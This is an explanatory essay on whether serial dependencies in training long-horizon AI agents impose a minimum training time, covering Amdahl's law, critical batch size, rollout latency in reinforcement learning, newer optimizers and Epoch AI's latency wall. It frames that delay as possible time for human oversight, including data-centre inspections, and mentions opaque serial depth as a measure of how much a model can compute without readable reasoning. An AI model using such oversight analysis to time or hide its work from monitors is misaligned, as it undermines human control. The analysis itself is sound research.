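# Serial depth limits on training and overseeing long-horizon agents

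## Serial depth, training steps and the case for a minimum training time

The serial depth of a computation is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra computers can run independent steps at the same time, but they can't start a step before its input exists. Serial depth therefore limits how soon a computation can finish, no matter how much hardware it uses.

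The idea is relevant to how companies train AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through many actions, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Training changes a model through a sequence of small steps, and under the simplest method each step must wait for the model to finish a set of attempts at the task. The wait is a minor problem when an attempt takes minutes, but if attempts took days, a thousand steps in sequence would take years, and spending more money could not shorten that time. Some forecasters expect AI that improves AI research to go from human level to far beyond it within months. A long enough wait would slow that down and might give people more time to check the systems. Whether training on long tasks has such a minimum time is an open question.

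### Total work and serial depth

A fence of 100 boards needs three coats of paint. Each coat takes five minutes per board and must dry for four hours before the next. The 300 coats take 25 hours of work in total, and a single painter who works along the fence three times needs all 25. A hundred painters with one board each finish in eight and a quarter hours, with fifteen minutes spent painting and the rest waiting for the first two coats to dry. Adding more painters could shorten the fifteen minutes slightly, but not the eight hours of drying.

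Computer scientists make this exact by drawing a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations with arrows from each operation to the ones that use its result. The number of operations is the total work, and the length of the longest path from input to output is the depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a circuit of depth d runs in time proportional to d when every operation has its own processor. Their example is a tiny neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer adds two steps to the longest path, the second four and the output three, so the depth is at most nine.

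Summing four numbers takes two serial steps rather than three, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Summing n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, so averaging the updates from 1,000 attempts at a task adds about ten steps to the chain, and averaging a million adds about twenty. Running many attempts in parallel therefore takes a lot of computation but adds almost no serial depth.

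Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a function as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it, so depth is a property of the problem rather than of a particular program for solving it. They also have to cap the size of the circuit, because a gigantic lookup table of answers would make almost any problem shallow. Claims about a minimum training time "even with unlimited hardware" need a similar cap, because with enough computers one could try every possible setting of a model's weights at once and find the best in a single round. No real stock of hardware comes near that size, since the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of weights.

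The literature on AI oversight uses a similar term, opaque serial depth, for the longest stretch of computation inside a model that passes through no human-readable output. It is a proxy for how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the term, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) refined it. The serial depth of a training run, by contrast, covers everything from the first change to the last, whether or not it is human-readable.

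The best-known limit on parallel computing dates from the 1960s. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that the parts of a job that resist sharing would hold back machines with many processors. The paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries Amdahl's name is short. If a fraction s of a job's running time is strictly serial, then N processors speed the job up by a factor of

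1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which can never exceed 1/s. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor and one of those hours is serial. A thousand processors bring it down to about 1.1 hours, a 91-fold gain. A million processors still cannot get it under one hour, so the speedup stops at 100, the same ceiling that Dive into Systems' *Parallel Performance Basics*, a textbook chapter, gives for this case.

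Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job. Engineers have long objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs, in which the parallel part grows and the serial part hardly does. This is true of AI as well, where a larger cluster is often used for a larger model. Big machines are therefore still useful, but they don't shorten the serial hour.

### How a model learns from a long task

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts in steps called updates. The training program chooses each update by averaging over a batch of examples or attempts. A larger batch gives a more reliable direction, so training needs fewer updates, but increasing the batch beyond what researchers call the critical batch size saves few more. Updates happen in sequence because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

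In the first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in existing text, so nothing has to happen in the world before an update. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and a reward is the score it earns. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that companies use to train agents. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action such as running code or clicking a link, gets a response, and repeats until the attempt ends. A script, a set of tests or another model then scores the attempt. The training program uses the scored attempts to update the weights, then sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts.

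When the reward comes only at the end of a task, this method has no training signal until the task is finished. If an agent spends forty turns fixing a software bug and the tests run after the last one, there is no score before then to show whether the third turn helped or hurt. The whole batch also has to wait for its slowest attempt. *APRIL* (2025) describes how a few very long responses can stall every other attempt and leave chips idle. In the systems it discusses, generating rollouts takes more than 90% of the running time.

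Gao and colleagues call training synchronous when new rollouts cannot start until the latest weights arrive. For fully synchronous training the limit on speed is simple:

elapsed time ≥ number of sequential updates × duration of one rollout.

The right-hand side does not account for the slowest attempts in each batch or the time needed to score attempts and compute new weights, so the real time is longer. The right-hand side is the same whether a company makes a hundred attempts per update or a hundred thousand, because it does not include batch size.

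With 1,000 updates and 8-hour rollouts, the minimum training time is 8,000 hours, or about 333 days. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any known training run. The 8 hours are the time the agent takes on the clock, whereas task lengths for AI are usually stated as the time a person would need. A job that fills a person's working day might take an agent twenty minutes, or two days if it includes a slow experiment.

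The steps measured so far are much shorter. Gao and colleagues timed synchronous-style iterations on software-repair tasks, using a model with 8 billion weights, 32 chips and 128 attempts per update. An iteration without failures took 366 seconds on average. The model's generation took 54% of that time, computing the update took 23% and setting up the environments took 15%. At that rate, 1,000 updates take about 102 hours, or a little over four days.

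The number of updates is as uncertain as their duration. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that a company would want around 100 updates of around 100 rollouts each. Another asked whether training an agent for month-long work requires a month-long training environment. The table includes both suggestions alongside the other cases.

| Duration of one update cycle (elapsed) | Updates | Minimum elapsed time |
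|---|---|---|
| 366 seconds (measured by Gao and colleagues) | 1,000 | about 4 days |
| 8 hours | 100 | about 33 days |
| 8 hours | 1,000 | about 333 days |
| 30 days | 100 | about 8 years |

### The argument in five premises

So far this is arithmetic about one way of training. Getting from there to a delay that no company can buy its way out of, and that makes AI easier to oversee, takes five premises:

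1. A given skill needs some minimum number of updates, however large the batch.
2. Each update has to wait for full-length attempts at the task.
3. No shorter task and no other training algorithm avoids that wait.
4. The resulting time is long compared with the pace of AI progress.
5. The people who oversee AI can use that time.

The first two supply the two numbers in the formula, and both are matters of degree. If a batch a hundred times larger let a model learn the same skill in 10 updates instead of 1,000, the minimum would fall from 333 days to 80 hours. If updates could go ahead while long attempts were still running, the product of the two numbers would no longer be a minimum. Companies already overlap updates and attempts to some extent, though Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, expect that attempts lasting weeks would force training to wait again.

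Premise 3 is a much stronger claim, because it covers every possible method. The formula describes one method, much as the depth of a particular circuit describes only that circuit, while premise 3 is like a claim about the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function. Showing that synchronous training on whole tasks is slow doesn't show that all training for those tasks is slow. At least two other approaches might be faster. One is to use reinforcement learning to make a model more robust at the parts of a long task, and to use prompting and longer running times to combine the parts. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, infers from OpenAI's description of its Deep Research product that it works this way. The other approach, which Taylor and Taylor favour, is to have a second model estimate midway how well an attempt is going,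 so that an update can use the estimate before the final score arrives, though any errors in the estimate then affect the update.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) supports the premise, though less strongly than it first appears to. It argues that AI cannot become good at most valuable work without practising it, and that the practice requires "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". On this view, simulations are not enough because success depends on the preferences of customers, voters and rivals, which nobody can know until those people act. If that is right, much of the waiting happens outside the data centre, where faster chips make no difference. But Reed's argument is mainly that the data does not exist yet, and a company could gather a lot of it at once by deploying thousands of agents in parallel. To establish a minimum training time, one must also show that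 each lesson depends on the one before.

What counts as long in premise 4 depends on how fast models improve. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that the length of research-engineering tasks that models could complete, measured in human working time, doubled about every seven months. At that rate it nearly triples during a 333-day run, so a model could be out of date by the time its training ends. Companies know this, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that training runs will if anything get shorter, because a long run misses improvements in methods that researchers find after it starts. The post is also one of the few sources to state plainly that reinforcement learning on longer tasks might lengthen training runs because each step takes more elapsed time, though its author did not expect this in the short term.

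The last premise concerns institutions more than computing. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* points out that inspectors who visit data centres periodically might miss a sufficiently fast training run. If they visited every three months, they would come at least three times during a 333-day run, but most likely not at all during a four-day run. Even during a slow run, though, inspectors would need to know what to look for and have the power to stop the run.

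### Elapsed time and reward per unit of compute

People often confuse this argument with another one, that long tasks make reinforcement learning computationally inefficient. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) quantifies this inefficiency. Predicting existing text gives a model at most about 16 bits of information per token, and perhaps 3 bits for most of training. A task that ends in success or failure gives at most 1 bit for the entire attempt, even when the attempt runs to 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the article guesses at a million tokens per attempt, which would give roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as text prediction. The article presents these figures as ceilings. A model may learn less, and partial credit can raise the ceiling.

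More hardware can make up for scarce information. The article quotes the technologist Steve Newman's worry about training on month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month". That rate applies to a single agent. A thousand copies, each working on its own project, produce up to a thousand bits in the same month, though the company pays a thousand times as much. More hardware doesn't remove the delay in Newman's remark, because attempts that build on the first month's lessons can't start until that month is over.

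How long a task takes also depends on more than how much computation it uses. An agent that starts a chemical assay and checks it eight hours later uses hardly any computation but delays a synchronous update for those eight hours. An agent that writes a million tokens on very fast chips may use a lot of computation and still finish within a few hours.

### Patel's question and Goedecke's answer

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has raised both concerns, though mostly the one about expense. In June 2025, Patel observed that an agent learning to use a computer may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job right, and thought this should slow progress (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). By April 2026 progress had not obviously slowed, and Patel offered a prize for an explanation. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* recalls two reasons people had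 given for expecting a slowdown. Longer tasks mean "many days' worth of work before we can even see" a result, so simple methods get less reward signal per unit of computation. Companies had also multiplied their spending on reinforcement learning so steeply between GPT-4 and OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1 and o3, that they could not immediately do it again. Patel asked what this reasoning had missed. Both reasons are about computation, and although the first also involves elapsed time, the conclusion Patel draws from it is about signal per unit of computation. The contest drew more than 600 essays on its several questions, and none of the three winners had chosen this one.

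Outside the contest, Sean Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* offers three explanations. The first is that companies may be getting far more out of the chips they have, mainly by fixing mistakes. Goedecke repeats a story that OpenAI's original GPT-4 run summed many small values in a number format too coarse to keep a large total accurate. The second is that people judge intelligence badly once it approaches their own, so progress may have slowed without anyone noticing. The third is that usefulness depends on much besides intelligence. When models became dependable agents in late 2025, the cause may have been better working memory, familiarity with tools, or persistence. Goedecke points to an Apple study in which models failed at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles (moving a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time) because they worked out that the solution would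 take hundreds of moves and did not start.

Parts of this bear on the premises, although none of it is about sequential waiting. Fixing a mistake that spoils updates reduces the number of updates needed to learn a skill, which lowers both the minimum training time and the cost. Keeping more chips busy lowers only the cost, unless it also makes each attempt faster. The point about persistence matters most. If the ability to do long tasks depends largely on a disposition to keep going, and a developer can instil that disposition with short tasks or changed instructions, then premise 3 is doubtful. But Goedecke speculates that models became persistent because companies trained them on longer and longer attempts, which would support the premise.

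Another possible explanation for the elapsed-time half of the puzzle is that the minimum training time was too short to notice. Suppose a company allows 90 days for 1,000 synchronous updates. The wait for rollouts becomes the limit only if each one takes more than about two hours and ten minutes. Patel's example of two hours' computer use is almost exactly at that threshold, if the two hours are elapsed time. The software tasks that Gao and colleagues timed are far below it, at six minutes for a whole iteration, but their model was small, and the largest companies do not publish the length of their rollouts. If frontier training was similar, a minimum training time would not yet have delayed anyone, so fast progress up to early 2026 is poor evidence against one.

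## Critical batch size: how far larger batches can replace sequential steps

The argument's first premise is that learning a skill takes some minimum number of updates, however large the batch. The best evidence comes from pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict existing text, because researchers have trained similar models at many different batch sizes and counted the updates. They find that increasing the batch size eventually stops helping. The batch size at which this happens depends on the amount of training data and the training algorithm, and it is several times larger for some newer algorithms.

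### Gradient noise

A training program measures a model's errors with a single number, the loss. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed. An update moves all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.

The exact gradient is an average over every text the model might learn from. Nobody can compute that, so the program averages over a batch instead. Different texts, such as a recipe and a court judgment, change the weights in different ways, so the gradient varies slightly from batch to batch. The difference between a batch's gradient and the exact one is called gradient noise.

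Larger batches reduce this noise just as larger samples make an opinion poll more accurate. If the B examples in a batch are independent, their variances add, so their sum has B times the variance of one example. Averaging divides the sum by B and its variance by B², which leaves 1/B of the variance of one example. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so a batch has to be four times as large to halve the error.

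Even a gradient without noise would only allow a step of limited length. It gives the slope at the model's present weights, and the slope changes as the weights move, so a step that is too long overshoots. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how the two limits combine. Let G be the exact gradient, H the curvature (how the slope itself changes from place to place) and Σ the covariance of the noise from a single example. If the weights move by a step of size ε along the batch's gradient, the expected change in the loss is approximately

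−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting. One part of that cost, GᵀHG, is there even without noise. The other part, tr(HΣ)/B, adds up the noise in every direction, weighted by curvature, and it shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the loss improves by

ΔL(B) = ΔLmax / (1 + Bnoise/B), where Bnoise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG.

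The gradient noise scale, Bnoise, is roughly the ratio of noise to signal in the gradient. When the batch is much smaller than Bnoise, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per update. When the two are equal, each update makes half the progress that a noiseless one would. Beyond that, there is little noise left to remove, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

Calculating curvature for a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly use a simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|². It equals the full noise scale only if the loss curves equally in every direction.

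### From noise to a number of updates

If each update makes only 1/(1 + Bnoise/B) of the best possible progress, training needs (1 + Bnoise/B) times as many updates. Averaged over a whole run, this gives

K(B) = Kmin (1 + Bcrit/B).

A model needs K(B) updates to reach a chosen loss with batch size B, and would need Kmin updates with an unlimited batch. Bcrit, the critical batch size, should be close to the average noise scale over the run. Training processes B × K(B) = Kmin (B + Bcrit) examples, and this number can't fall below Kmin × Bcrit.

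Suppose Kmin is 1,000 and Bcrit is 8,000.

| Batch size | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 9 million |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 16 million |
| 64,000 | 1,125 | 72 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,008 | 1,008 million |

Increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 8,000 saves 7,000 updates but uses 7 million more examples, or 1,000 for each update saved. Increasing it again to 64,000 saves another 875 updates and uses 64,000 more examples for each update saved.

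Beyond the critical batch size, saving more time takes increasingly large amounts of compute, but a company in a hurry can use larger batches anyway. It still needs at least Kmin updates. A company already training at Bcrit uses twice Kmin, so even an unlimited budget would at most halve its number of updates. Researchers estimate Kmin by extending a fitted curve, because nobody trains with an unlimited batch.

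McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on eight tasks and found that it fit most of them well. The simplified noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across a range from 20 images for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for agents playing the video game Dota 2. That is better than one might expect from a derivation that, they write, involves "many unfounded assumptions". For example, they consider only the next update and assume that every step has the ideal length.

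They also found that the critical batch size typically grows tenfold or more during a run. As the model improves, the exact gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so each update has to average over more examples to estimate the gradient's direction. The number of weights cancels out of the noise scale, which suggests that a larger model should need larger batches only if it reaches a lower loss.

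### Measurements on language models

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues tested that prediction in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They trained models of five sizes, from 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, on a public collection of web text (C4). For each batch size, they retuned the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, and related settings, then counted the updates needed to reach the same loss. They held the learning rate constant within each run and kept a running average of the weights, so each run could continue until it reached the target. Most training schedules instead shrink the learning rate towards an endpoint fixed in advance.

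Their critical batch size is smaller than the one in the formula above. They define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more updates than it would if every doubling of the batch had halved the updates. In the worked example, that is a batch of about 1,600, which takes 6,000 updates and 9.6 million examples. A company using that batch size could still cut its updates nearly sixfold by using larger batches and processing more examples in total.

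When model and data grew together, at about 20 tokens per weight, the critical batch size followed

B* = 93.2 × N^0.47,

with N in millions of weights and B* in sequences of 512 tokens. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, could use batches about three times larger. When the researchers held the data at about 3 billion tokens and enlarged only the model, the exponent dropped to 0.087, so that a tenfold larger model could use batches only 22% larger. In a third set of runs they gave a single 302-million-weight model more data, and the critical batch size rose much as it had when both grew. The growth comes almost entirely from data.

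*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from the research institute Epoch AI, restates the result as a critical batch size of 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. (*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the same exponent but a coefficient of 22.91.) Dividing D by this batch size gives the number of updates, which grows as D^0.53. Ten times the data thus takes about 3.4 times as many updates, even when the batch size grows to stay at the critical value. By Epoch's formula, a run at the critical batch size takes about 130,000 updates on 1 trillion tokens and about 440,000 on 10 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations, because the largest runs behind the rule used only about 24 billion tokens.

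A law with a different shape leads to a similar conclusion. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, models the final loss as

E + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ,

where N is the number of weights, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of updates. An infinitely large batch removes the third term but leaves the fourth as it was. So this law also implies that every target loss requires some minimum number of updates. Schaipp fitted it to 246 results from another group's training runs. In the fitted law, as in Zhang's experiments, the curve of updates against batch size depends heavily on data and hardly at all on model size.

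The new law also corrects an error in the older formula, which implies that a batch of one example always makes the best use of data. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data is much larger than one and grows with the amount of data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) calls this the optimal batch size and distinguishes it from the critical batch size. But Schaipp's law predicts loss poorly at the largest and smallest amounts of data, and one of its fits implies that loss could fall to zero, which is impossible because text is never fully predictable. So although the law is good evidence that a minimum exists, it is a poor way to calculate one.

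### Measuring the limit during a run

The noise scale is attractive because a single run is enough to estimate it, and the GPT-3 technical report mentions using it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that it is unreliable for language models. Its theory assumes that each training step follows the gradient directly, but developers usually use Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. The simplified version also assumes equal curvature in every direction. When Merrill and colleagues computed it for two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, it was several orders of magnitude below the batch sizes that worked in practice.

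Their alternative is to test larger batches directly. They start several branches from a saved copy of a partly trained model, each with a different batch size and a learning rate scaled by the square root of the increase in batch size. Each branch trains on 2 billion more tokens. The critical batch size is the largest one whose loss stays within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. They acknowledge that the 0.01 threshold is arbitrary. The method also assumes that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the same procedure and uses the noise scale only as an intuition for where the curve turns.

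For both models, the critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues used this curve to plan a new training run of OLMo 1B. They began with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. This run took about 89,000 updates, compared with about 157,000 for a run that stayed at 1,024 documents. The run with growing batches had a slightly lower final loss but did slightly worse on a set of question-answering tasks.

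A third run is more relevant to anyone trying to shorten training. It used 4,096 documents per batch from the start, which was too large for early training, and finished in about 39,000 updates. Its final loss was 2.5506, against 2.5486 for the small-batch run, which the researchers count as a degradation. It also had the worst question-answering score of the three. A company that cared mainly about elapsed time might accept both for a 75% cut in sequential steps.

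If the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, the number of updates will grow in proportion to the data, and a run on 100 trillion tokens would take about 6 million updates. If the critical batch size keeps growing as D^0.47, the same run would take about 1.5 million. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the earlier rule. Their measurements stop well short of the amounts of data where the two would differ much.

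### Newer optimizers

Most of these measurements used Adam or AdamW, but the critical batch size can depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. SOAP estimates how the gradients of different weights vary together, switches to coordinates in which they are nearly independent, and applies Adam there.

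*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, in which NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Nano model on 3 trillion tokens. With AdamW and batches of 25 million tokens, training took 120,000 updates (3 trillion ÷ 25 million). With Muon and batches of 75 million tokens, it took a little over 40,000, because batches were smaller at the start. Average coding scores were about equal (61.9 for Muon and 62.2 for AdamW), and the Muon model did slightly better in mathematics (81.5 against 79.7). In other comparisons, Muon and SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW got worse as batches grew.

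Larger batches lowered Muon's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 58.2 with batches of 25 million tokens to 55.6 with 75 million, though even the lower score beat AdamW's 54.5. The model's design probably also helped it train with such large batches. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Khona and colleagues give the example of a model that sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so that each expert processes about 3% of the batch. Most of the weights therefore train on much smaller batches than the full batch size, and a model without experts might not train as well with the same increase in batch size.

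Smaller experiments give conflicting results on how Muon's advantage changes with batch size. *Muon* (2025) reports that its token saving over AdamW grows with batch size, but *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) finds that, in a 320-million-weight language model, Muon's lead was clearest at small and moderate batches and narrowed at the largest. Some of the disagreement may come from how people read the graphs, since *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns that a visible bend in a plot of updates against batch size may not mark a critical batch size. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of how a network memorises facts and shows that Muon still gains from larger batches after plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, has stopped gaining.

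Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimizers at each batch size, always training on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo, an older related optimizer. A developer who wants the fewest updates should therefore switch optimizers as the batch grows, and a limit measured with only one optimizer will understate how far larger batches can replace sequential steps.

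Their last experiment suggests that much of the need for many small steps comes from a few directions in which the loss curves sharply. Partway through a run, they increased the batch 16-fold, which raised the loss compared with continuing at the small batch. They then kept small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of roughly 85 million directions and used large-batch updates in the rest. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training, whereas using 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The experiment did not reduce the number of sequential updates, because the sharpest directions still received every small-batch update in turn. But a better way of handling those directions might allow much larger batches.

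On this evidence, premise 1 holds for a particular algorithm, data set and target loss. The comparisons of new optimizers test whether quality is maintained at a given batch size. They do not estimate Kmin, so it is unknown how far the minimum has moved. Whether any minimum applies to every possible algorithm is a theoretical question. Reinforcement learning has its own batch limits.

### The latency wall

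A long chain of updates takes little time if each one is fast. Epoch AI has estimated how fast a pretraining update could be with unlimited chips, and used that to estimate the largest model anyone could train in three months. It calls this limit the latency wall.

An update sends data through the model's layers in order to make predictions, then back through them to compute the gradient. When many chips share the work of a layer, they have to exchange results after each matrix multiplication, and a message between chips takes some minimum time however little it contains. Epoch assumes 9 microseconds per exchange, two multiplications per layer and 120 layers. Counting both directions, an update takes at least

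2 × 2 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

About 1.8 billion such updates fit in three months. Epoch also assumes that developers train a model of N weights on 20N tokens, in batches of 4 million tokens, the size used for GPT-3. Training then takes 20N divided by 4 million updates, so a model with about 400 trillion weights would use all 1.8 billion. Training that model would take about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, around 400,000 times as many as the largest run Epoch knew of when it made the estimate.

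This figure dates from 2024. In a broader analysis that year, Epoch AI put the wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations, but expected shortages of electricity, and then of chips, to stop growth much earlier, at around 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

Doubling the batch size quadruples the amount of computation that fits into a three-month training run. It halves the number of updates needed for a given amount of data, so a model twice as large can be trained on twice as much data in the same time. Doubling the length of the run has the same effect. NVIDIA's batches of 100 million tokens are 25 times larger than the batch in Epoch's calculation, which would raise the limit about 625-fold, to roughly 10³⁴ operations, if models stayed 120 layers deep. But models would probably get deeper. Epoch expects depth to grow with model size about as fast as batch size does, in which case the two effects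 roughly cancel.

Epoch's fuller model has a second, lower threshold, above which chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Epoch estimates this threshold at 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or 3 × 10³⁰ if batches grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found. Epoch suggested in 2024 that other optimizers might allow still faster growth, and NVIDIA's results with Muon and SOAP are early evidence that they can.

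Current pretraining runs are far from being limited by sequential delay. Each of the 120,000 updates in NVIDIA's AdamW run has an unavoidable delay of 4.3 milliseconds, which adds up to less than nine minutes. If each update had to wait for an eight-hour attempt at a task, the run would take about 110 years, so anyone training agents this way would have to use far fewer updates.

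## Critical batch size in reinforcement learning and the effect of longer tasks

Reinforcement learning on language models uses far fewer updates than pretraining, often a few hundred or less. Longer tasks might require more attempts per update, which a company can run at the same time on more chips, or they might require more updates, which have to happen one after another.

Suppose an agent learns a task that takes 8 hours of elapsed time in 100 synchronous updates, or about 33 days. For a task ten times as long, each attempt takes 80 hours. If 100 updates are still enough, training takes 333 days, even if each update needs ten times as many parallel attempts. If the agent needs 1,000 updates, training takes about nine years.

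Theory and experiments suggest that a longer wait for the reward mainly increases the number of attempts per update. The number of updates might also grow if a long task involves skills that build on one another, but experiments have hardly tested this so far.

### Why delayed rewards make gradients noisier

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training program estimates the gradient from one attempt as

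ĝ = r × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H)],

where r is the final score, H is the number of actions and π(a|s) is the probability that the model chooses action a in situation s. Each term in the brackets is the direction in which to move the weights to make one of the actions more likely. The score multiplies every term equally, so a successful attempt reinforces its mistakes along with its good decisions. If an agent fixes a bug but reads the wrong file along the way, the update encourages it to read the wrong file again. Useless actions cancel out only over many attempts, because they turn up in failures as well as successes.

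Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, work out how quickly this noise can grow. Each term averages to zero over the actions that the model might have taken, and the terms from different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the average squared length of each term is at most C, the variance of ĝ is at most CH. The noise scale, which compares this variance with the squared length of the exact gradient g, is then at most

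CH/|g|² − 1.

The gradient estimate from an attempt with ten times as many actions can therefore be about ten times as noisy, or worse if the exact gradient shrinks as tasks get longer. With ten times the noise, a developer needs about ten times as many attempts, each with ten times as many actions, so the total number of actions rises about a hundredfold.

Wei and colleagues also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, giving the reward only at the end. A small neural network swings up and balances a pole in Pendulum and controls a jointed runner in HalfCheetah. The researchers used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and the training program reinforces those that score above the group's average.

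| Actions per attempt | Noise scale in Pendulum (attempts) | Noise scale in HalfCheetah (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

Making attempts 40 times longer raised the noise scale by a factor of 41 in Pendulum and 28 in HalfCheetah, though most of the increase came as attempts grew from 5 to 25 actions.

Noise alone should not change the minimum number of updates, Kmin. In the formula for the number of updates, K(B) = Kmin (1 + Bcrit/B), noise affects only the critical batch size, Bcrit. With ten times the noise, keeping the number of updates the same requires ten times as many attempts per update, which adds almost no serial depth. But a company without enough chips to run the larger batch needs more updates, so training takes longer. If Kmin is 100 and the batch stays at 1,000 attempts, raising Bcrit from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the number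 of updates from 200 to 1,100.

### Dota 2, handwritten digits and Cotra's forecast

McCandlish and colleagues predicted in 2018 that sparse rewards and long horizons would raise the noise scale. Their hardest test was Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a large map. The noise scale was higher in the full game than in a version where two players fight in a small part of the map. Training on the full game at many batch sizes would have taken too much compute. Their figure for its critical batch size, more than 10 million observations, is therefore only a lower bound, taken from the batch size the Dota team already used.

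According to OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), the best batch size for the full game of Dota 2 is more than 10,000 times larger than for the simple Atari game Pong. OpenAI concluded that harder tasks would allow more parallel training. But Dota 2 differs from Pong in much more than length, and McCandlish and colleagues suspected that the gradient noise came from its greater variety of situations.

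Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated the effect of the horizon with an artificial task. An agent labels one handwritten digit after another and gets a point for each correct label. Since the digits are independent, each reward depends only on the latest label. The researchers nevertheless made the training program credit each reward to earlier labels too, over a horizon of h steps. The covariance of the gradient is then approximately

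Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2),

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π is the noise from crediting actions that had nothing to do with the reward. At h = 1 the second part vanishes. At long horizons it grows in proportion to h.

Since a proportionally larger batch cancels the extra variance, Hilton and colleagues predicted that the number of labels needed to reach 99% accuracy would be a constant plus an amount proportional to h. They tested horizons from 1 to 256 steps, and the results fit the prediction closely, though less well for short horizons and large models. The experiment supports the theory behind larger batches, but it doesn't directly show that the number of updates stays the same, because they counted labels rather than updates.

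Another result from the same work bears more directly on the number of updates. On StarPilot, a shooting game, Hilton and colleagues used a program that tried doubling the batch size during training and kept the larger batch if it worked better. The chosen batch size grew roughly as the 0.84 power of the number of interactions so far. At that rate, processing a hundred times as many interactions would take only about twice as many updates.

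The digit experiment partly tested an assumption in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how large a transformative AI model would need to be, then estimated the computation needed to train it. As Hilton and colleagues describe it, the report assumes that the data needed for training grows in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which accounts for sparse and noisy rewards as well as delay. Their result supports this assumption for long horizons. For shorter ones, noise in the task can outweigh the effect of the delay, so doubling the horizon can require much less than twice as much data.

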